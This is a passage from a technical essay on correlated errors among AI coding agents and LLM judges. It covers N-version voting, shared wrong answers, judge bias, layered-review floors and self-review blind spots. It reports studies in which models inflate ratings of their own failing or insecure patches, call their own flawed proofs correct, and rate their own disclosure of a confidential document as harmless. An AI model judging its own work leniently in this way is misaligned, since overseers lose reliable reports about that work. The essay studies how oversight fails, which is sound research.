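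Changing the agent system or the programming language made little difference to which inputs caused failures. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs (34 of 52), compared with 55% of those from different systems (87 of 158). The share was 63% for pairs in the same language and 55% for pairs in different languages. Different agent systems sometimes used models from the same developer, because OpenCode ran some of Google's Gemma models, but the matching failures were too widespread for this overlap to explain them.

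### The circle mistake

Most of the overlap came from one geometry problem. Several of the 15 launch conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the failures were concentrated in two of those conditions. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

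The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. If one angle is larger, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points don't fit.

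Judging by the published failure counts, 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs because of this mistake. They include programs in all three languages. The mistake rarely affects the final result, perhaps partly because of the masking Bishop described, so a program that contains it has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Ron and colleagues also found that the specification is ambiguous about whether a program should measure the angle between three points on the inside or the outside. The choice would make no difference with exact arithmetic, but the programs must compare numbers with a supplied function that treats nearly equal values as equal, so the two choices give different answers in borderline cases. Some of the Gemini programs measured the angle on the opposite side from the reference program, so they were counted as failing on inputs where their method was arguably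 just as consistent with the specification.

This ambiguity can explain at most ten of the 429 coincident failures, because the circle mistake accounts for the other 419. Ron and colleagues write that most of the errors go back to weaknesses in the specification, but the specification is clear about the circle, and the mistake was in the programs' geometry.

Knight and Leveson reported a similar problem with angles in 1986. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which also gives different answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson blamed the students' poor understanding of numerical analysis, not the specification. The fault made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

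A more detailed specification could have prevented the circle mistake by explaining how to find the smallest circle. But every program would then have used the same method, and an error in the explanation would have affected them all. Knight and Leveson saw the same trade-off in UCLA's 64-page specification.

It's not clear why so many models made the same mistake. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible cause. The launch task has been public since the 1980s, so the models may have learned from the same flawed solutions, or the circumcircle may be the formula that comes up most often for three points and a circle. Each configuration produced only one program, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would repeat the mistake on a second attempt. It also covers only one task, and newer models may well get the geometry right but share some other mistake.

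### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted the inputs on which the majority of each group failed. The average was 131 inputs, 66% fewer than the average of 387 for a single program. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, or 56% of all single-program failures. The other 47 programs failed on 173 inputs each, on average, and groups of three drawn from them failed on about 123. Excluding the bad program therefore reduces the benefit of voting from 66% to 29%.

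More testing would have removed the bad program anyway. A program that fails on about 1% of inputs has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, but almost no chance of passing 1,000. Voting still protects a buyer who cannot run more tests, because nobody knows in advance which program is the bad one. But Ron and colleagues had a reference program that could check any number of answers, and a developer in that position could deal with a program this unreliable more easily by testing longer than by voting.

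Voting helped much less with the circle mistake. On the 419 affected inputs, 18 of the 48 programs fail, so θ is 0.375. Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts that a majority of three will fail on 32% of those inputs, or about 132. Ron and colleagues observed 131 failures after voting, so nearly all of them came from this one mistake. The average single program fails on 157 of the 419 inputs, so voting removed only about a sixth of these failures.

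The bad program also made the failures look less dependent than they were. It failed so often that other programs' failures would have coincided with its own fairly often even if they were independent. Without it, the number of coincident failures expected by chance drops from 115 to about 31, while the actual number stays at 429. The actual number is then about 14 times the expected number, up from about four times.

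Littlewood and colleagues had tried removing the worst program from the 1986 data in the same way. The table compares the two experiments.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million, one program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Improvement from voting | 19 times | 3 times |
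| Without the worst program: one program | 354 | 173 |
| Without the worst program: majority of three | 32 | 123 |
| Improvement from voting | 11 times | 1.4 times |

Individually, the agents' programs failed about half as often as the students', but in groups of three they failed more than three times as often, probably because the agents' mistakes were more alike. The circle mistake appeared in 18 of the agents' 48 programs, whereas, according to Bishop, no single fault appeared in more than four of the students' 27.

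The comparison is rough because the two teams generated their test inputs differently and used different reference programs. The benefit of voting can also vary widely within one experiment. In the NASA study of 20 programs, Littlewood and colleagues found that it ranged from about twofold to 64-fold, depending on the simulated conditions.

### Two programs that have to agree

These results weaken Hatton's case for buying several ordinary versions instead of one good one, at least when coding agents write the versions and a vote decides the output. With the worst program excluded, a developer would pay for three programs to get 29% fewer failures. Any single program from Codex would have done better than the average group of three, although the developer could not have known that beforehand. But an extra program from an agent costs far less than an extra team of programmers, so even a small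 improvement may be worth the money.

A second program is more useful if work stops when the two programs disagree. With the worst program excluded, a randomly chosen pair of the remaining 47 fails together on about 53 inputs in a million, compared with 173 for a single program. The second program therefore exposes about 70% of the first one's failures. The error correlation is about 0.3, as in the running example, so the failures are far from independent.

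Someone would then have to settle about 240 disagreements per million inputs. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a coding agent's change that is awaiting approval can usually wait while an engineer works out which program is right. The engineer who finds the fault can then fix it permanently. Bishop reports that in a rerun of the reactor experiment, comparing the programs with each other exposed 31 of 33 distinct faults.

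Comparing the programs reveals a mistake only if they give different answers. Two programs that both use the circumcircle will agree on all 419 inputs they get wrong, so comparing them for longer will not reveal the mistake.

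## How far language models share errors, and what that does to layers of review

The circle mistake came from a single geometry task, so it is little evidence of how often language models share errors in general. Public leaderboards are more useful because they record many models' answers to the same thousands of questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard.

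### The same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They excluded questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Helm's questions have four options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random picking would give 12.7%, and the average pair matched 42%.

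Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose 70% of mistaken models choose one of the three wrong answers, 20% choose another and 10% choose the last. Two mistaken models choosing independently would then match 54% of the time. Errors in the answer key also raise the measured match rate, because two models that both give the right answer would count as sharing a wrong one. Much of the 60% may therefore come from the questions rather than from any special similarity between the models. Even so, a second check could still fail, because a wrong option that misled the worker may also mislead the checker.

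More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, the wrong answers of two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy matched about 13 percentage points more often than those of two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, high accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared company (nearly 7) or a shared base architecture (nearly 8).

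A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, but a match that close strongly suggests a common origin.

### When the judge would have made the same mistake

Shared errors distort the grades one model gives another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

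Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would, by chance, both be right on 64% of questions and share a wrong answer on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a near tie from a confident choice.

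Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. One large Qwen model passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, even though the Llama model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% right against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that making a judge less similar would make it stricter.

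Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. They worry that models will share more blind spots just as their mistakes become harder for people to find. But better models make fewer mistakes. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their error correlation is 0.2, the joint-miss formula implies that both miss 7.2% of errors. If the miss rates fall to 10% while the correlation rises to 0.5, both miss 5.5%. The pair misses fewer errors, although the second checker catches only 45% of what the first missed, down from 64%.

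### What a different family buys

An obvious response to shared errors is to pair models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged fixed claims from five datasets. A joint miss here means both models accept the same false claim. To compare families, the researchers used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate whether it treats a claim as true.

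Pairing across families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but joint misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and joint misses rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The joint-miss formula helps explain why so little changed. If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims, they both miss the same claim 9.8% of the time at a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% of the time at 0.26. Choosing a second checker from the same family that misses 15% would give the same improvement. About half of the improvement disappears if the miss rate of both checkers rises from 20% to just over 21%.

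Two of the five families in the experiment contained a single model, so those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison without them. The miss rates were then nearly equal, the correlation fell from 0.36 to about 0.30 with the first kind of probe, and joint misses still fell by only about one point.

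Accuracy also explains why probes did better than the models' own yes-or-no answers. Probes of the first kind reduced joint misses from 13.3% to 9.1%. The part expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

Joint-miss rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a far wider spread than the one-point difference between families. A team choosing a second checker would learn more by testing particular pairs on its own kind of work than by looking at who developed the models.

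### A minimum that needs no answer key

A team reviewing new work usually has no answer key for counting joint misses. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to establish a minimum number without one. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and show each model the two claims separately. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has accepted a false claim. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same error, whichever claim is false.

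Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The guaranteed minimum is then 6%, while the real joint-miss rate is 10%. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth.

For the models' own answers, the minimum accounted for 71% to 98% of joint misses, depending on the dataset, partly because many models answered yes too often. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the range was 30% to 78%. A low minimum does not mean fewer errors, because training a model to answer opposite claims consistently could bring the minimum close to zero without reducing the number of errors it makes.

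The method could work for code review. A team could ask each reviewing model whether a change handles an empty list correctly and, in a separate session, whether it fails on one. The two questions have to be exact opposites, because the guarantee does not hold if the correct answer to both could be yes.

### Why overlap can be 16% or 60%

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, reported much less overlap. They asked models to decide whether an AI agent's research report, or the long record of its coding session, met one written requirement. People had also labelled all 2,458 cases. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding sessions. Peng and colleagues concluded that the errors depended more on each model's habits than on how hard the requirement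 was to check.

This figure is compatible with Kim and colleagues' 60% because the two measure different things. Suppose two models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and each gets 100 wrong. They are both wrong on 30, and on 18 of those 30 (60%) they give the same wrong answer.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Errors both made, out of errors either made | 30 of 170 | 18% |
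| Error correlation | (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Share of one model's errors that the other got right | 70 of 100 | 70% |

On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100% for every pair.

If Peng and colleagues' overlap is the kind in the table's second row, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding sessions, given how accurate the three models were. The observed figures would then correspond to error correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.25, close to the 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found across model families.

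Errors are much more correlated among some newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their error correlation was 0.56, which would mean that both models in a pair were wrong in about 42% of the cases where at least one was. Across six frontier models, errors by judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as errors by Google's Gemini models (0.40).

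Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap between 0.2 and 0.56. When models check requirements, they can err in opposite directions. On the coding sessions, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini and Claude were more permissive. Strictness leads a model to reject good work and permissiveness leads it to accept bad work, so the two errors can't occur on the same piece. Some pairs of faults in the reactor programs that Bishop described also couldn't coincide.

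Wrong labels can also make judges' errors look correlated, particularly when the judges are very accurate. If 2% of the preferred responses in a test were labelled wrongly, three perfect judges would all be marked wrong on them. For judges with an 8% error rate, these mislabelled cases alone would create a correlation of about 0.23. Peng and colleagues had two groups of people label every case separately and then settled the disagreements, which should have removed many such errors.

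The low overlap of 20.6% is only modestly encouraging for code review. It counts both good work wrongly rejected and bad work wrongly accepted, but only the second kind of error lets a bug through. Two permissive models could share far more than 20.6% of their missed bugs. Only 145 of the 843 coding requirements were unmet, so there were few chances to observe such misses.

Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.07. The small judges were wrong about 34% of the time, yet by the joint-miss formula one of them would expose about 55% of the errors of a frontier judge with an 8% error rate. A second frontier judge would expose about 40%. But the small judge would disagree with the frontier judge on 35% of cases, compared with 6% for the second frontier judge, and someone would have to settle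 those disagreements.

### Nine judges and two votes

When there are more than two checkers, researchers often summarise the correlation as an effective number of votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

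Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the error correlation for all 36 pairs. The average was 0.391. The effective number of votes for k judges with average correlation r is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The formula comes from survey research. Interviewing four people from one household is less informative than interviewing four strangers, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. Correlation makes the variance of the average 1 + (k − 1)·r times as large as it would be for independent votes. Dividing k by that factor gives the number of independent votes with the same variance. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

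All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Using models from different developers helped little here too, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

Some of these errors may be differences of convention. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and the models called sentences contradictory too readily. If they all use that word more loosely than the public does, that one habit, like the ambiguous instruction on Swain and Guttmann's tax form, would produce many shared errors. Convention probably doesn't explain all of them, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

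The effective number of votes doesn't measure how accurate the votes are. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the three frontier judges amounted to 1.41 effective votes and five small open-weight judges to 2.77, yet the frontier majority was right on 93% of cases and the small-model majority on 71%. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, but together they did better than any one of them. Kohli's panel, by contrast, was no better than its best member.

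A team can also use a panel's disagreements to choose which items a person reviews. The majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right on 72% of items. If a person had instead decided every item on which the judges disagreed, and got them all right, 29 errors would have remained in 1,000 items. The person would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 items.

### A floor under layered review

In layered review, a change goes through only if no reviewer objects, so the important quantity is the share of errors that every reviewer misses. Suppose a fraction b of errors is invisible to all of them, and each layer independently catches a share d of the rest. After n layers, the share of errors that remains is

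b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ

This is the beta-factor model in a different form. The table uses b = 0.1 and d = 0.7. The last column shows what someone would predict after measuring one layer's 37% miss rate and assuming that the layers fail independently.

| Layers | Errors that remain | Predicted from independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 18% | 14% |
| 3 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 0.7% |

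The remainder never falls below 10%, however many layers there are, even though the error correlation between any two layers is only 0.19, lower than most of the correlations in this section. A two-layer trial might not reveal the problem, since in a sample of 100 errors the difference between 18 and 14 could easily be chance.

A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce the share of errors that get through from 12.4% to 10.7%. Halving the share that none of the layers can catch would reduce it to 7.6% with only three layers. After a few layers, then, it is better to look for a reviewer that can catch some of those errors than to add another that can't.

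Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all reviewers miss the same error. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all errors, and every pair's misses are uncorrelated. If the three are fully independent, 12.5% of errors get past all of them. But suppose instead that a quarter of errors get past all three, and each remaining quarter gets past only one reviewer, a different one each time. Each reviewer still misses half, and each pair still jointly misses a quarter, as independence predicts, but now 25% of errors get past all three. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that this problem is general and argued for directly measuring how often all the models fail together.

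Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same problem. Every model failed on 5.2% of open-ended mathematics problems, 7.9% of coding tasks and 12.7% of graduate science questions that required a written answer. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models' errors predicted only 2.3% for the mathematics problems. When the science questions were multiple-choice, almost every question was answered correctly by at least one model, probably because at least one of 67 models is likely to pick the right option by luck.

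These figures give only a rough idea of b. The mathematics result rests on 17 problems, and some of these may reflect mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would make every model appear to fail. Chen measured whether models could solve a problem, but a model may be able to spot an error in a solution to a problem it could not solve.

### Errors that survive one check are harder to catch

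Real errors differ by degree in how hard they are to catch. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives each error its own probability of getting past a check. Suppose half of errors have a 10% chance of getting through and the other half have a 90% chance. The first check lets through 50% of all errors, but nine in ten of those are the hard-to-catch ones, so an identical second check lets through 82% of the errors that reach it. With each further check, the remaining errors are harder to catch on average.

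In Han's main example, half of an AI system's answers are wrong, a check passes 30% of the wrong answers on average, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the rate expected if the checks were independent. After ten, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times the expected rate, even though no error in the example is impossible to detect. Doubling the number of checks eventually divides the failure rate by only about three, whereas doubling the number of independent checks roughly squares a small failure rate.

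Extra checks can make the accepted work worse, because reviewers also reject correct answers. In another of Han's examples, each check passes 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after 20. By then, many of the remaining answers are errors that nearly always pass a check, and few correct answers pass as reliably. This matters less where a rejected change goes back for repair, as it usually does in software teams.

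Han tested the theory only on simulated data and knew of no measurement of this correlation for a real agent and its reviewer. But Peng and colleagues' results fit the general idea. When they ran the same model several times and took the majority verdict, most of the improvement came within three to five votes. More votes removed random mistakes, but not the ones the model made every time.

A team could measure the correlation by collecting real errors from its agent and running the reviewer on each at least twice. Finding the exact floor takes much more work. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error were too few to reliably distinguish errors that a reviewer never catches from errors it catches 3% of the time, but 50 were enough. The distinction matters little for a team with three layers of review, because an error that each layer catches 3% of the time still gets past all three 91%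 of the time.

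## Whether a model overlooks errors because they are its own

When a model reviews its own work, the worker and the checker have exactly the same training, so their blind spots should overlap more than those of any other pair. But a model can miss its own error for at least three reasons. It may lack the knowledge to recognise the error, whoever made it. The earlier conversation may anchor it, so that it follows the same reasoning to the same conclusion. Or it may be more lenient with work that appears to be its own.

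Each reason has a different remedy. Missing knowledge requires a better-informed reviewer or outside evidence. A fresh session like Song's should prevent anchoring, and leniency should disappear if nothing in the prompt suggests who wrote the work.

### Self-correction before and after reasoning models

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had language models answer questions, review their answers and then answer again. With no outside feedback, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

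Earlier papers had reported gains, but in their experiments the correct answers determined when the model stopped revising. That makes improvement almost automatic. The common-sense questions have five options, so after a wrong answer, two different random guesses among the other four will include the right one half the time. Such guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it actually reached.

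GPT-3.5 showed little tendency to stick to its own answers. It must have abandoned about half of its correct answers to the common-sense questions, or more. An accurate model also has more correct answers to spoil than errors to fix when it answers again. GPT-4 got 4.5% of the mathematics problems wrong, so even if it had fixed every error, spoiling one in 21 of its correct answers would have cancelled the gain. A reviewer that only reports problems for someone else to settle does less damage, though its false alarms still take up time.

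Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models often check themselves without being asked. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models used such phrases in only 1% to 2% of answers.

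*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight reasoning models reflected on a mathematics problem after first reaching an answer. This further reasoning raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, so a second look no longer made the models worse. But over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

Those percentages understate the value of self-checking because they include answers that were already correct. If a model's first answer is right 70% of the time, a 3-point gain means it fixed a net tenth of its errors. The percentages also leave out errors the model fixed before it reached any answer. Still, a tenth is not much, and *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after an answer fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

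*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reports that a proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier model easily found flaws. The proof writer had started as a copy of a verifier, so it probably didn't miss the flaws simply because it lacked the skill to find them, although later training may have weakened that skill. Training a model specifically to review its own work can help.

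They then changed the reward, giving 76% of the weight to the proof and 24% to the model's assessment of it. A worthless proof earns nothing if the model rates it as perfect, but 0.24 if the model accurately identifies its flaws. A correct proof that the model rates as correct earns 1. After this training, when the model failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof.

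### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, presented the same error in two positions to try to rule out missing knowledge as the reason a model overlooks its own errors. In one condition, the user's message contains the error, such as a statement that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the experimenter writes the identical statement into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but leaves it in its own reply, missing knowledge can't explain the failure.

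The benchmark scores how often the model ends up with the correct answer, and defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

This definition of "blind spot" is narrower than the usual one because it excludes errors that the model would miss wherever they appeared. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models run without reasoning. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the three sets of errors.

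| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's own reply | In its own reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple slips | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics with a planted mistake | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics with mistakes from model-written solutions | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, with no training. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while typical transcripts in two large reasoning datasets contain 30 and 170 such words. Training one small model on 5,306 examples from a reasoning dataset reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with.

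In the benchmark, unlike in a self-review, the model isn't asked to check anything. Its own reply can naturally end at "The answer is 3", but when a user makes the same claim, the model has to respond. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a habit of stopping there, which "Wait" interrupts, and may have little to do with trust in the model's own work. Every answer in the benchmark is also wrong, so a word that made a model doubt everything would score just as well. GPT-3.5's results in 2023 showed that such doubt can lead a model to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

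Planted errors also differ from natural ones. A model would almost certainly have got 1 + 1 right if no error had been planted, so it has the knowledge to correct the error. Its own errors tend to come from problems it finds hard. Tsui took errors that small models had made and not corrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the rest, it's unclear whether a model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Tsui therefore warns against reading the 64.5% as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in real use.

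### Vulnerabilities that their authors could recognise

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), a study of insecure code, found far more unused knowledge. The researchers had language models write code for security-sensitive tasks, then proved that some of the code was vulnerable using a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula.

In a typical case, the code reserves memory for n four-byte integers by multiplying n by 4. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result wraps around to zero after about 4.3 billion. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 4, so the program reserves room for one integer but then writes more than a billion.

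Blain and Noiseux sent 89 pieces of provably vulnerable code back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable, ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large. They evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but had not applied it when writing the code. Telling the models beforehand to follow good security practice lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

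The models missed about a fifth of the cases, even though they were asked to look for security flaws. The experiment also included no safe code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Mistral Large's perfect score could therefore reflect either an ability to detect flaws or a tendency to call code vulnerable whether or not it is.

Several differences could explain why these models recognised 79% of their errors while Tsui's recognised at most 11%. Blain and Noiseux told the models what to look for, which also helped the nurses who checked chemotherapy with an itemised list. Their models only had to flag a problem, while Tsui's had to reach the correct answer without being asked to check. Tsui's models were also small. Neither result shows whether the conversation that produced the work would have made the review worse.

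### Where the patch appears in the conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same work at different places in a conversation. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness out of ten, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The patch appeared in a user's message in a new session, in the model's previous turn, or in the same reply as the rating.

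In the new session, the model rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch appeared as the model's previous turn and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. In these two settings, ratings rose most for failing patches, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

Some shifts were much larger. One model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own earlier action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. These are extreme cases, and the bias did not appear for every model and task. Letting one model reason more did not consistently help.

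When the patch stayed in the user's message, stating who wrote it had little effect: a model's average rating typically varied by less than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. Position alone was often not enough to inflate ratings either, since the inflation shrank and often vanished when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch where the rater's earlier turn would be. When essays that the raters hadn't written were put in that position, only three of ten models rated them more favourably on average.

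In the coding tests, a model seems to strongly inflate its ratings only when it really produced the text and the text's position marks it as the model's own. Missing knowledge can't explain the change, because the same model rated the same patch more harshly in a new session. The model may recognise its work and judge it less strictly, as Khullar and colleagues suspect, or it may be anchored, continuing a line of thought that comes naturally to it. The result doesn't cleanly separate the two. Either way, a developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on other people's patches will probably overestimate how well it reviews its own.

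Separate evidence points to anchoring. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a language model was less likely to change its answer, even after receiving contrary advice, when that answer was visible in its context. This resembles a primed check, except that the first opinion is the checker's own.

Labels had a stronger effect in other experiments. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) used a task in which models selected parts of a narrative. Most judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. Without labels, the apparent preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was.

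*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that the preference score for Claude's texts fell from 60% to 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. The drop could reflect the brands' reputations, so it doesn't necessarily show that a model prefers its own work.

The type of task may explain why labels mattered so little for code. Tests can show whether a patch works, while a label has more room to influence the choice between two narrative selections. Removing labels takes almost no effort, so a team can do it before researchers settle the question.

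### Weak judging that looks like favouritism

Many studies of self-preference ask a model to choose between its own answer and another model's, then count how often it picks its own when that answer is wrong. But a judge that can't tell which answer is right will also do this fairly often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. It counts a preference for the judge's own work only to the extent that the judge picks its own wrong answer more often than the replacement.

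On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers 36% of the time, less than one percentage point more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own 65% of the time, 23 points more often than it favoured other models'. Across the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, controlling for how often a model favours other models' wrong answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Most of the apparent favouritism came from difficulty in judging the question, which hiding the author would not fix.

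Larger models tended to show more of the remainder, so it still matters. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models favour their own text simply because they find it predictable. It used a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks and only 1.03 for health questions, so predictability does not seem to explain the whole effect in code.

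*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a medical answer gets from the model that wrote it with the rank it gets from outside judges. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a gap between them can't come from differences in answer quality. It can still come from differences in what the judges know, because a model will overrate any answer that contains a mistake it shares, as the judges in Kim and colleagues' study did.

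The same problem affects a finding by Lu and colleagues, who had models verify solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The better a model was at solving the problems, the more likely it was to accept wrong solutions from itself or its own family, and the slightly less likely it was to accept wrong solutions from other families. A strong model's few errors are mostly on problems that are hard for it, while a weaker model from another family also makes errors that are easy to spot. A stronger model could therefore accept more of its own errors simply because they are harder to spot.

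### Judges that favour their students

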